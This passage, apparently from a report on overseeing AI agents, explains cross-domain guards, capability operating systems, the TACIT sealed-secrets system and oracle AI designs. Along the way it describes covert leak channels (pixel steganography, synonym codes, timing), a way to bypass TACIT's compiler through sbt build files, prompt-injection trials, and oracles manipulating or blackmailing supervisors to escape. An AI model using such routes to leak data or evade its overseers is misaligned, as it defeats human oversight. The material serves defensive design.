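3. **Check the result.** A separate component, which receives the simplified file over a one-way link, compares it with a strict grammar. The grammar might allow up to 5,000 characters of text, wind speeds from 0 to 200 and a picture of exactly 800 by 600 pixels. The component accepts or rejects the file and never tries to repair it.
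4. **Release and log.** Software on the secret side turns the simplified file back into an ordinary document and delivers it. The guard records where the document came from, which checks it passed and what the decision was.

If the file fails, the guard can hold it for a person to review. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against telling the sender why it failed.

The conversion software is the part most likely to fail. Word files are complicated, and a malicious one may exploit a flaw in the converter to take control of it. The design allows for this because a hijacked converter can send only what fits the grammar, and the checker never has to open a Word file. The attacker could change the forecast but not send a macro. The Directorate also recommends resetting the components that process complex files after each session, so that an attacker who gets into one can't stay there.

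Documents leaving a classified network need their own route and checks, because the main danger is a leak. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, lists the separation of import and export among the NCSC's principles.

The NCSC revised its approach in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) states that no single appliance between two networks can eliminate the risk. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency now describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in the data as it moves, and is phasing out its original import and export patterns. The older principles will remain part of its assurance scheme for the medium term.

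### Why guards rebuild files

Antivirus software searches each file for malicious content, but it can find only what it has been programmed to recognise. The NCSC wrote its guidance for organisations whose attackers can find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about and use several of them together. Rebuilding a file works against unknown attacks because the converter doesn't have to recognise them. For example, it removes all macros, whether or not they are harmful.

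Rebuilding files causes problems for legitimate users. A spreadsheet may lose its formulas, and a digital signature on the original file will no longer match the rebuilt one. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends telling users that the guard will change their data and how this could affect their work.

Anything the simpler format can express also survives rebuilding. A false wind speed looks exactly like a true one, and a prompt injection hidden in the forecast arrives intact as plain text. Rebuilding therefore protects well against malicious code but very poorly against prompt injection.

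### Why the checker has to be simple

The argument for strict grammars comes from language-theoretic security. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues propose treating all the valid inputs to a program as a language. The code that reads the input then only has to decide whether a message belongs to that language. Attackers often get in when this code accepts a message that its programmer never expected.

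Some languages are much easier to check than others. A machine with a small, fixed memory can check a message made of two digits for the hour, two for the minute and three for a ship's heading. Checking brackets inside other brackets takes more memory, because the machine has to keep track of which ones are still open. Some formats are powerful enough to contain any program. Checking these can be equivalent to the halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no general method can solve. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to avoid such formats.

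A second reason for simplicity is that the guard and the program that finally receives the message have to read it the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe an experiment with the certificates that prove a website's identity, in which researchers put several names into one certificate. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name, which belonged to the attacker. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for two banks, and Firefox accepted it for any site. A guard that read certificates as OpenSSL did would have detected nothing wrong, and a Firefox user behind it could have trusted a fake bank.

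A general method can determine whether two grammars of the simplest types describe exactly the same messages, but no such method exists for the more complicated types.

Rebuilding also reduces disagreements between the two readers. A presentation by the Apache Software Foundation (2025) shows how its Daffodil software reads a message into named values and writes a new message from them. In the example, Daffodil reads "rLimit=5;rpngx=-7.1E8" as a whole number and a decimal and writes both back out. The secure side receives only what Daffodil wrote, so unusual formatting that one program accepts and another misreads need not reach it.

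Existing protocols don't always fit a simple grammar. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) gives the example of requiring two parts of a message to match, which is awkward to express even in a grammar that allows nesting. It proposes running several simple parsers on the same message and combining their yes-or-no results. This keeps each parser manageable, but someone must also verify the combination. People designing a new format for an AI agent can avoid the problem by using fixed fields.

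Sassaman and colleagues say that a perfect parser would leave attackers far fewer ways in but would not make the rest of the system safe. The program that acts on a valid message can still have flaws.

### From position reports to prose

Position reports are among the easiest messages for a guard to check. Armed forces already exchange many of them in fixed formats, and Tresys Technology (2019) lists machine-readable descriptions of several of these formats, including the one used by Link 16, a military data link.

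A simplified ship report might give one of 512 ship numbers, the minute of the day, the latitude and longitude to a hundredth of a degree, the heading in whole degrees and a speed from 0 to 60 knots. It can carry at most about 63 bits. The guard can check the range of every field and compare the position with the last report, since a ship can't travel 500 miles in an hour, but a believable false position will still pass. Before passing the report to an ally, the guard can also round the coordinates to whole degrees, which hides the ship's exact location and cuts what the coordinates can carry from about 29 bits to 16.

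The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that fixed-format messages have a separate field for their classification. The guard can then block a message marked "secret" from reaching a network that isn't cleared for it.

A photograph is harder to check, because the guard can count the pixels but can't easily detect data hidden in them. An attacker can hide data in the lowest bit of each colour value, since changing that bit alters the colour too slightly for anyone to notice. An 800-by-600 photograph with three colour values per pixel has 1.44 million such bits, enough for about 2,800 encryption keys of 512 bits each. Shrinking the picture and rounding its colours destroys data hidden this way, but an attacker who expects this can use larger patterns that survive. The Directorate considers the methods of hiding data effectively unlimited and concludes that a guard handling complex files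 can reduce such leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them.

Prose is harder still to check because the secret can be in the meaning. A guard can search for forbidden words, such as the code name of an operation, but a writer can describe the operation without naming it. A writer can also hide a code in word choices while the text still reads like normal English. Choosing between "ship" and "vessel", or "leaves" and "departs", at 20 points in a report can convey 20 bits, enough to give away a four-letter password.

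### The human release officer

Classified systems often rely on a person to approve outgoing data because computers are bad at assessing prose. Under Australian government rules, a trustworthy person should review and authorise data before anyone exports it from a SECRET or TOP SECRET system.

The Australian Signals Directorate expects reviewers to know the subject well enough to judge how sensitive the information is. It also warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. For example, a reviewer is unlikely to notice a code in the choice of synonyms, even though they may recognise a paragraph of secret information.

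AI agents would make the volume problem much worse. A release officer who spends two minutes on each message can read 240 in an eight-hour day. If each of the 1,200 OpenAI agents from the previous section sent one message an hour, they would produce 240 messages in 12 minutes. An organisation could hire more officers or sample the messages, but sampling would mean releasing some messages unread.

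### What guards cost in time and money

Checking fixed messages takes little time. In about 2020, Forcepoint, which sells guards, advertised delays as low as 1.3 milliseconds for structured data. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes a checker built into a configurable chip, where malicious software on the main processor can't interfere with it. On short military messages, the checker achieved up to seven times the throughput of ordinary networking software.

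In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a presentation for the US Department of Defense, Adam (2024) estimates that building and approving a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Adam recommends buying an existing guard where possible and giving it new rules or message descriptions. Even then, the changes have to go through security testing.

Loughry's main example of delay is the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt*, which was due to receive a new cross-domain system during a nine-month overhaul in 2007. The certified version of the operating system would not run on the processors then on sale, and its manufacturer no longer sold the older ones. Changing the operating system meant certifying the guard again. The carrier sailed without the new system, and a team later flew out to install it at sea. The ship waited almost 17 months in all,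 mostly for certification testing. Loughry describes such delays as routine.

The US government has since tightened its requirements through the Raise the Bar programme. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* says the programme covers the design, testing and use of all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information, as well as those sold for export. According to Green Hills Software, a supplier, the first standards date from 2018, and a White House memorandum of January 2022 required agencies to report their progress towards meeting them. *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, from Owl Cyber Defense, another vendor, predicted that checks would become more rigorous, that this would affect cost and performance, and that some companies would leave the market.

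The NSA keeps the standards on Intelink, a government network, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the extra expense has improved security. Neither Adam nor the Australian Signals Directorate gives figures for how long a human review takes or how many leaks reviewers miss, which would be the most useful numbers for anyone hoping to oversee AI this way.

The slow approval process need not rule out guards for AI, even though developers replace their models far more often than armed forces replace guards. If the certification covers the message format and the checker, an organisation can change the model without repeating the approval process. Adding a comment field to the format, however, would require new rules and new tests.

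### Putting an AI agent behind a guard

A guard could easily check the ranges and the label in the bug-fixing agent's three-field messages, but it couldn't distinguish dead code from the password check. A release officer might not do much better. Release officers usually decide whether a message reveals a secret, and someone who knows the subject can often do that by reading the message. Judging a repair also requires knowledge of the program.

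If the agent sets the classification labels on its own messages, it could leak a secret by marking it "unclassified". A trusted program therefore has to set the label, based on what the agent has read. A cautious rule would treat everything the agent writes after opening a secret file as secret, but an agent that works with secret files all day would then send nearly everything it writes to the release officer.

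Most current agents have far less protection than this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some have even basic network filters, such as a list of permitted web addresses. It argues that agents may also need limits on which services they can call and which accounts they can message, because they often handle sensitive information that could leak through a channel that seems harmless.

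Governments are trying to give AI access to information at several levels of classification. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the US Air Force's AI strategy prioritises automated multi-level security. A multi-level system stores information with different classifications in one place and shows each user only what they are cleared to see. An AI system could then work without waiting for documents to cross between networks. But the Australian Signals Directorate considers multi-level systems necessarily complex and very hard to assure. According to its guidance, last updated in 2021, Australia had no authorised multi-level systems.

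Digital Watch reports that the NCSC cited the use of AI to find weaknesses among the reasons for its 2026 revision. If AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws in complicated file-reading software, it matters more that the final checker is small enough to verify.

A language model would fit better as the converter than as the final checker. As the checker, it could recognise a secret that somebody had paraphrased to avoid the forbidden words, but the text it was checking could contain instructions aimed at it, and nobody can verify a language model as they can a short grammar. The design already assumes that an attacker may take control of the converter. In that position, the model could read a letter and fill in a fixed form, which the simple checker would then inspect. The form could still contain a false answer, so whoever acted on it would need another way to find out whether it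 was true.

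## Capability operating systems and languages

A capability system limits what a program can reach, whereas a guard checks what the program sends. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource, such as a file, and grants the right to use it. In an operating system where programs can act only through capabilities, a program can affect only what it has been given. This makes complete mediation feasible, and researchers have proved that the code of one such system achieves it.

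### A program that can name only one file

Most operating systems keep a permission list for each file, recording which users may read or change it. A program normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it. If Alice starts a spell checker, it can change any file that Alice can, including her tax return, although it only needs the letter she is writing. It can open the tax return with just the file's name, which may be guessable.

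In a capability system, Alice gives the checker a capability to the letter. The system has no command that lets the checker look up other files by name, so it can't even request the tax return.

When a Unix program opens a file, it gets a number called a file descriptor, which Shapiro (2004) describes as a capability to that one file. But the program can also open other files by name, so its descriptors don't limit which files it can use.

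Norman Hardy, who led the design of the capability system KeyKOS, described how permission lists can go wrong. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save its debugging output to a file in that directory, which happened to hold the company's billing records. The compiler overwrote them, even though the user had no right to change them, because the operating system had no way to determine on whose behalf the compiler was acting. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a capability to the output file, and had none for the billing records.

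An AI agent that reads a malicious bug report is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has its user's permissions and takes file names from a stranger.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects some security researchers' objections that capabilities are no better than permission lists and cannot confine a program. It also rejects the claim that capabilities cannot be revoked. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion, the Linux developer Theodore Ts'o raised the more practical objection that basic Unix commands for opening, renaming and deleting files would all need an extra argument for the capability. This would break compatibility with POSIX, the standard that Unix programs follow. Ts'o still liked the idea of making programs state which privileges they were using. The loss of compatibility helps explain why these systems have remained uncommon.

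### How KeyKOS, EROS and seL4 pass messages

Tymshare began developing KeyKOS for IBM mainframes in the 1970s. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania redesigned it for ordinary processors and called the new system EROS. Researchers in Sydney later built seL4, a microkernel, which does only the jobs that an operating system's core can't leave to other programs. In all three systems, a program acts on anything outside itself by using a capability, usually to send a message to another program.

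According to Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, every request to the seL4 kernel uses a capability, and a program has no authority beyond the capabilities it holds. Sending a message works like this:

1. The program names a slot in its own table of capabilities, such as slot 3, and asks the kernel to send a message using whatever is there.
2. The kernel looks in the slot. The program can't write to the table directly, so it can make up a slot number but not a capability.
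3. If the slot holds a capability to an endpoint (a kind of mailbox), the kernel checks that the capability includes the right to send.
4. The kernel delivers the message to a program that has the right to receive from the same endpoint.

A program without a capability to the network driver can't use the network, whatever code it runs. It also needs a capability for each region of memory it uses.

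When seL4 starts, one program holds all the authority. It creates the other programs, gives each its capabilities, deletes its own capabilities to them and exits. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved that, after this setup, a group of programs can never gain more authority over anything outside the group than it started with, as long as no capability connecting the group to the rest of the system includes the right to pass on capabilities. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell and colleagues (2011) extended the analysis to the kernel's actual code and proved that a program can't change data without the authority to write to it.

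These kernels are small enough to analyse, as Anderson required of a reference monitor in 1972. Shapiro, Farber and Smith (1996), in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*, reported that EROS needed less than 64 kilobytes of privileged code. The verified version of seL4 has 8,830 lines of C.

Checking a capability on every request takes little time. In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) compared the system's basic operations with similar ones in Linux and found their performance generally comparable. This was despite performance not being a high priority. Slides about EROS by Shapiro and colleagues ranked it last of five, with security and integrity first. An overseer of AI would hardly notice a small difference in speed, because a language model can take seconds to write its message.

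### What the EROS proof covers

EROS addresses the confinement problem that Lampson described. A customer with private data uses a trusted program called the constructor to start a stranger's program. The constructor checks every capability the stranger's program would start with. It accepts those that can't carry information out, such as read-only access to a dictionary, and those the customer has approved. If it finds any other, such as one for sending messages to the program's author, it reports that the program isn't confined, and the customer can refuse to run it.

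Read-only access to a folder may not stop a program from writing elsewhere, because the folder might contain a capability to do so. EROS handles this with weak capabilities. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (2002) explain that any capability a program reads through a weak one becomes read-only and weak too, so the restriction extends to everything reachable through the folder.

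Shapiro and Weber (2000), in *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*, proved that if a program's starting capabilities pass the constructor's check, nothing the program does later will open an unapproved route out. This is useful for overseeing an AI because the check happens once, before the program runs, and nobody has to read the program's code.

The proof is about a mathematical model of a class of capability systems that includes EROS. It applies to a real kernel only if the kernel behaves like the model, so a programming mistake in the kernel could break the guarantee. The proof also covers only the communication routes that capabilities create, so a confined program could still signal through timing.

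### seL4's proof of one-way flow

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, removed much of the first weakness by proving a result about the C code. They divided the system into partitions, each containing one or more programs, and used a policy to specify which partitions may send information to which. They assumed that all the programs are malicious and cooperate with each other, and that the attacker knows the whole configuration and the kernel's code. Under these assumptions, they proved that a partition can't learn anything about another partition's private data unless the policy allows it, apart from what it can infer from timing.

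The one-way link in their example would suit the bug-fixing agent, with the agent in partition 1 and the repair tool in partition 2. The agent writes its proposal into a page of memory that the tool can read but not change. It then sends a notification through an asynchronous endpoint, where the sender never waits. This is close to a data diode in software. The main drawback, as with a diode, is that the agent can't find out whether the tool has read the page. If it writes a second proposal too soon, it overwrites the first.

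The kernel has to check the receiving endpoint's state to deliver a notification, so Murray and colleagues had to prove that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is. This proof was among the hardest parts of the work. Their configuration rules out seL4's ordinary synchronous messages between partitions when information should flow only one way. The sender of such a message waits until the receiver is ready, so the receiver can signal back by choosing when to accept. The malicious program did much the same to the gateways that the Pump replaced.

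The proof also revealed a leak that people who had worked on seL4 for years hadn't considered. The kernel destroys an object when the last capability to it disappears. A program that deletes its own capability can notice whether this happened, and so learn whether another partition still holds one. The researchers solved this by putting a spare copy of every capability that crosses a boundary into a table that no partition can reach, so no partition can delete the last copy. This also prevents anyone from removing a link between partitions while the system is running.

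The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code work correctly, and so does the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later dealt with the compiler by proving that the finished binary matches the C code.
- Whoever set up the system distributed the capabilities correctly.
- Devices such as network cards can't write directly to memory.
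- Only the timer can interrupt a partition. Programs that control other devices have to keep checking them for new data.

The proof does not cover exact timing, and Murray and colleagues knew of ways to exploit this. Each partition gets a fixed slice of processor time, but it can slightly delay the next partition by making a request to the kernel just before its slice ends. Partitions can also affect each other's speed through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An engineer can refuse requests near the end of a slice or empty the cache at every switch, but either measure reduces performance. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can close every timing channel on modern commodity hardware, and that a realistic aim is to slow these channels down.

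The work took about 51 person-months, on top of the 25 person-years an earlier team spent proving that the kernel meets its specification. That is a lot of effort for 8,830 lines, but nobody has to repeat it for each new AI model. A partition can also hold a complete Linux system, so a coding agent could keep its shell, compiler and tests inside and lose only direct access to everything outside. This is much less restrictive than taking the shell away, although the agent would still have to do without the internet.

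### Typed contracts in Singularity

The seL4 proof does not limit what the agent writes into the shared page, which could be a three-field repair or a stolen password. Similarly, Shapiro explained in a 1999 mailing-list post that the EROS kernel moves a run of bytes without interpreting their structure. The receiving program, or a checker in front of it, has to enforce the message format.

In Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research in the 2000s, processes shared no memory and communicated only over channels, each with exactly two ends. Every channel had a contract that listed the messages each end could send, the type of every field and the order in which messages could come. A contract for the bug-fixing agent might let it send one proposal, consisting of a repair, a file and a line, and then require it to wait until the repair tool sends "received". The compiler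 would reject any code that could send a comment over this channel, or two proposals in a row. Programmers had to use a special version of Microsoft's C# language to get these checks.

Singularity did not allow a purely one-way contract with repeated messages. Its senders never had to wait for room in a buffer, so a fast sender could have filled up the memory. To prevent this, the designers required every repeating part of a contract to include at least one message in each direction. This solves the overflow problem that Story and den Besten had with their diode, but it brings back the timing leak that the Pump was meant to reduce.

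### Sending requests without waiting in E

The programming language E, which Mark Miller and others developed in the late 1990s, reduces the time programs spend waiting for replies. An E program can send a request to an object on another computer and carry on immediately with a promise, which stands for the answer until the answer arrives. The program can send requests to the promise itself before the answer is known.

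Suppose an agent needs a remote server to find the file that handles logins, run that file's tests, and add the results to a report. If a message takes 100 milliseconds to go there and back, and the agent waits for each answer before sending the next request, it waits about 300 milliseconds plus the time for the tests. In the programming language E, it can send all three requests at once, addressing the second to the result of the first and the third to the result of the second. The server works through them in order, and the agent waits about 100 milliseconds plus the time for the tests.

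Saving a fifth of a second hardly matters for a language model, but if a person reviews the agent's requests once every evening, the same technique cuts three days to one. The reviewer also sees the whole plan at once, which makes it easier to notice harmless-looking steps that add up to something harmful.

Chaining only works when the agent knows in advance what to do with each answer. If its next step depends on which tests fail, it has to wait for the results or send instructions for every possibility. E's promises also eventually deliver their answers to the sender, so communication is asynchronous but not one-way. An overseer who wanted both chaining and one-way communication would have to keep the answers on the server and let the agent refer to them without reading them.

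### TACIT

An agent that sends instructions for every possibility is, in effect, sending a program. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe TACIT, a system they built at the Swiss university EPFL. Its agents write short programs in the language Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects it if it uses a resource it wasn't granted. Existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to TACIT without modification, but whoever sets one up has to remove its ordinary shell, or the agent can bypass the compiler.

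In KeyKOS and seL4, the kernel checks capabilities while a program is running. TACIT also tracks them earlier, when the program is compiled. Scala values have types, such as text or whole number, and in TACIT a function's type also records which capabilities the function can use. A program that needs files requests a directory and gets a capability that works only inside one marked block of code. The compiler rejects any attempt to carry the capability out of that block, and attempts to open a file outside the directory fail when the program runs. For network access and external commands, the program must name the addresses or commands it wants, and it can use no others.

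#### Working on secrets without seeing them

TACIT treats the model that runs the agent as a possible attacker, so the agent must never see secret data. When its program reads a secret file, the content arrives in a sealed container called `Classified`. The program can apply a function to the content, but only a pure function, which means one that has no capabilities and so can't write a file, send a message or have any other side effect. The result is sealed as well. If `secret` is a sealed text and `report` is an ordinary file, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

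- `secret.map(text => text.length)` passes. It counts the characters and seals the answer.
- `secret.map(text => report.write(text))` fails, because the function uses the capability to write to `report`.

If the program prints a sealed value, the user's screen shows the real content and the agent receives only asterisks. For tasks that need language skills, the program can send sealed text to a second model that the user trusts, perhaps one running on the user's computer. That model's answer comes back sealed.

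Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares confidential contracts and summarises what has changed. Its program fetches the contracts, finds the differences, has the trusted model summarise them and saves the sealed summary. The agent sees none of the text. A sandbox, which limits what files and network addresses a program can reach, would not be enough here, because the agent is allowed both to read the contracts and to communicate with the company that runs its model. A leak would only require passing data from one permitted action to the other.

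The compiler also has to forbid Scala features that could hide a capability from it, such as forcing a value into a different type. A crash could also reveal secret information to the agent, for example if a function crashes only when a password begins with a certain letter. TACIT therefore turns a crash into an ordinary failure value, which the container can seal.

#### The safety trials

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a directory of API keys (passwords that programs use), a database and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks and combined each with 10 prompt injections, for a total of 120 trials. Some injections were simple instructions to print the secrets, while others included a false claim that the secrets were only test data or Scala code ready to run. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to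 be somebody entitled to them, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency.

They ran all 131 trials with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax's M2.5, first with the secrets sealed and then with them as ordinary text. The percentages show how often no secret appeared in the agent's output.

| Model and form of the secrets | 120 injection trials | 11 malicious requests | All 131 |
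|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sealed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary text | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, sealed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary text | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% |

The totals make the unprotected agents look safer than they were, because most trials were injections that both models usually resisted. When a user asked for the secrets, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of 11 trials.

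Zero leaks in 131 trials is still consistent with a leak rate of about 2%, so the better reason to trust the sealed version is that the compiler applies the same rule whatever the model writes. The case for it is less complete than the case for seL4. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted form of Scala they use still needs such a proof. Users also have to trust the Scala compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, TACIT's own library of about 1,000 lines and the second model.

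The agents could still work when the secrets were sealed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks and MiniMax M2.5 completed 90.0%, compared with 83.3% and 88.3% when the secrets were ordinary text. These results aren't evidence that sealing improves performance, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection, which counted as a failure.

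TACIT also did well against AgentDojo's attacks. In 1,926 trials across two models, one attack counted as successful, because the agent quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's recommendation, although it booked the right hotel. The results for ordinary work were uneven. On the office tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini-high completed 52.9% with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL, a competing defence. On the travel tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 64.3% with TACIT and only 1.4% with CaMeL. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, but each did much worse than the other on one of these sets of tasks.

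#### The effect on ordinary work

Odersky and colleagues used two benchmarks without any attacks to test whether writing Scala makes agents worse at tasks. In τ²-bench, an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Three models were each tested in both settings, and all six scores were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. Odersky and colleagues think the models benefited from clearly typed results and the compiler's error messages.

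On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 solved 43.3% with ordinary tools and 41.7% with TACIT. That is a difference of five problems, which could easily be due to chance. If the drop is real, it is probably because coding agents rely on shell commands, which are more awkward to use through TACIT.

Compiling a program usually took less than a second. On τ²-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs failed to compile at first, depending on the model and the task, and the agents normally fixed them in one or two attempts.

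These results suggest that models can write an unusual kind of Scala well, but they don't measure the effect of restricting an agent's actions. In the customer-service tests, for example, TACIT offered the agent the same actions as the ordinary tools, such as cancelling a reservation. Nobody has yet shown how much less an agent gets done when its overseer withholds some of those actions, which a narrow interface would require.

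#### What TACIT leaves out

TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A pure function can't send a message, but it can run for an extra second if the first bit of a key is 1, and the agent can notice the delay. At one bit per 20-second run, leaking a 512-bit key would take just under three hours.

External commands are a bigger gap for coding agents. Once TACIT starts another program, the compiler cannot control what that program does. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox for important systems. Their examples of safe commands include sbt, a tool for building Scala projects. But an sbt project's build instructions are a program, so an agent that can edit them and then run sbt can do anything the sandbox permits.

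Odersky and colleagues also do not guarantee that the agent's results will be correct. Hidden instructions in a contract could make the trusted model write a false summary. The summary would stay sealed, so nothing would leak, but the user would read it and might believe it.

TACIT gives the agent a wide, two-way interface. The agent can write programs of any length and see every result that isn't secret. The compiler limits what these programs can do, so an overseer can leave them unread, and the agent can do far more useful work than it could through a three-field message. But this guarantee depends on someone correctly marking data as secret and leaving out dangerous capabilities. If a password is in an ordinary source file outside the protected directory, the agent can read it and send it to any address it has permission to contact.

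### Misusing what it was given

Alice's spelling checker can't access her tax return, but it can replace every word of her letter with nonsense, because correcting the letter requires the right to change it. Likewise, the bug-fixing agent could delete the password check using only its capability to propose repairs. Neither program would break any rule that EROS, seL4 or TACIT enforces. The proofs establish where authority and information can go, not whether a program uses its authority as its owner intended.

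A program's influence also extends beyond the capabilities it holds. If the bug-fixing agent can only send messages to the repair tool, it can still do whatever the tool will do in response. Suppose the tool makes each repair and then runs the project's tests with full network access. An agent that can add code to a test can then use the network without holding a capability to it. To know what the agent can do, an overseer has to trace the capabilities of every program that acts on its messages, and of every program those programs trigger.

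Designers can reduce the damage by giving the agent a capability to a small forwarding program instead of to the source code. The forwarder holds the real capability and passes on only certain changes. It might let the agent add a missing check but never delete a line, and allow at most ten changes a day. Such a rule would protect the password check, but it would also prevent the agent from removing dead code. The overseer can cut off the agent at any time by switching off the forwarder, though somebody still has to find and undo any bad repairs the agent has already made.

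## AI that may only answer questions

AI safety researchers use the term "oracle" for an AI that can only answer the question it is given. It has no tools or network connection, so it can affect the world only through what people do after reading its answers. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked whether an AI would be safer if it could only answer questions. They worried that machines might become far more intelligent than people while having flawed goals, and giving such machines good goals had proved harder than expected. They concluded that a question-answering AI, or oracle, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

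### The reader as a way out

An oracle is still dangerous even if its computer has no technical flaw, because somebody reads its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) list ways an oracle could manipulate its readers. It could pretend to be kind, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers that look reasonable but change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release.

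In informal games, one person played the oracle and another played its supervisor, and the oracle's player reportedly often talked the supervisor into letting the oracle out. These games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real laboratory, but a real oracle might be more persuasive than a human player.

Armstrong and O'Rourke then assume a worst case in which the oracle's overriding goal is to escape and at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released. A sufficiently intelligent oracle will find that answer and give it. They propose two designs that are meant to be safe even in this case. The first removes the dangerous answers from the oracle's options, and the second removes its incentive to give them.

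### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people write beforehand, leaving out any that might lead to its release. The oracle picks an answer, people act on it, and after a set time they reward the oracle according to what happened and end the episode. The simplest list is "yes" and "no". For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody can make that estimate with much confidence.

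Suppose the list contains five companies, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. If *r* is the chosen company's final rank, the reward is (5 − *r*)/(5 − 1). The oracle gets 1 for naming the best performer, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

This reward has a weakness, because people can read the answer and act on it before the week is over. Suppose company A's shares would have risen by 5% and company B's by 4%, but investors push up whichever company the oracle names by another 3 percentage points. Either answer would then be correct, so the oracle could choose between A and B for any reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

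The list can also contain options that are hard to score. If people ask the oracle which of several research projects to fund, they can fund its choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. This doubles the cost, and the oracle gets its reward only after both projects have produced something.

The design assumes that the oracle cares only about the reward for its current answer. An oracle that cared about later rewards could spread a plan over many answers, each harmless alone. Two oracles could do the same together. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 messages that people consider safe, but nobody has considered all 1,024 pairs.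 Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. That rules out questions such as the combination to a lock, where half the answer can't be tested alone.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. It works like this:

1. People ask for a quantity *F* that a machine will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit next quarter.
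2. The oracle gives its answer, *o*, without knowing whether anybody will read it.
3. In most episodes, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer.
4. In a few episodes, chosen at random, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. A program waits until *F* is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. *S* is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle does best on average by giving its true expectation of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², which penalizes the square of the error. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 always loses 4 points, while a forecast of 8 loses either 16 or 0, an average of 8.

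The reward is zero whenever people read the answer, so an oracle that optimizes only for this reward gains nothing by influencing them. It forecasts what will happen if nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, it was partly self-fulfilling. The company earned 70% of what it would have earned anyway, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 shows the difference:

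| Forecast | Profit if hidden | Squared error if hidden | Profit if published | Squared error if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would answer 10.5 and would seem perfectly accurate, although its own forecast had raised the profit by 4.5. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. In the experiment, its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody read them.

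A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it is a nuisance for an investor, but it is what people want from a warning. If an oracle forecasts that a dam will fail in March if nobody reads the forecast, engineers can read it and repair the dam. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted harm.

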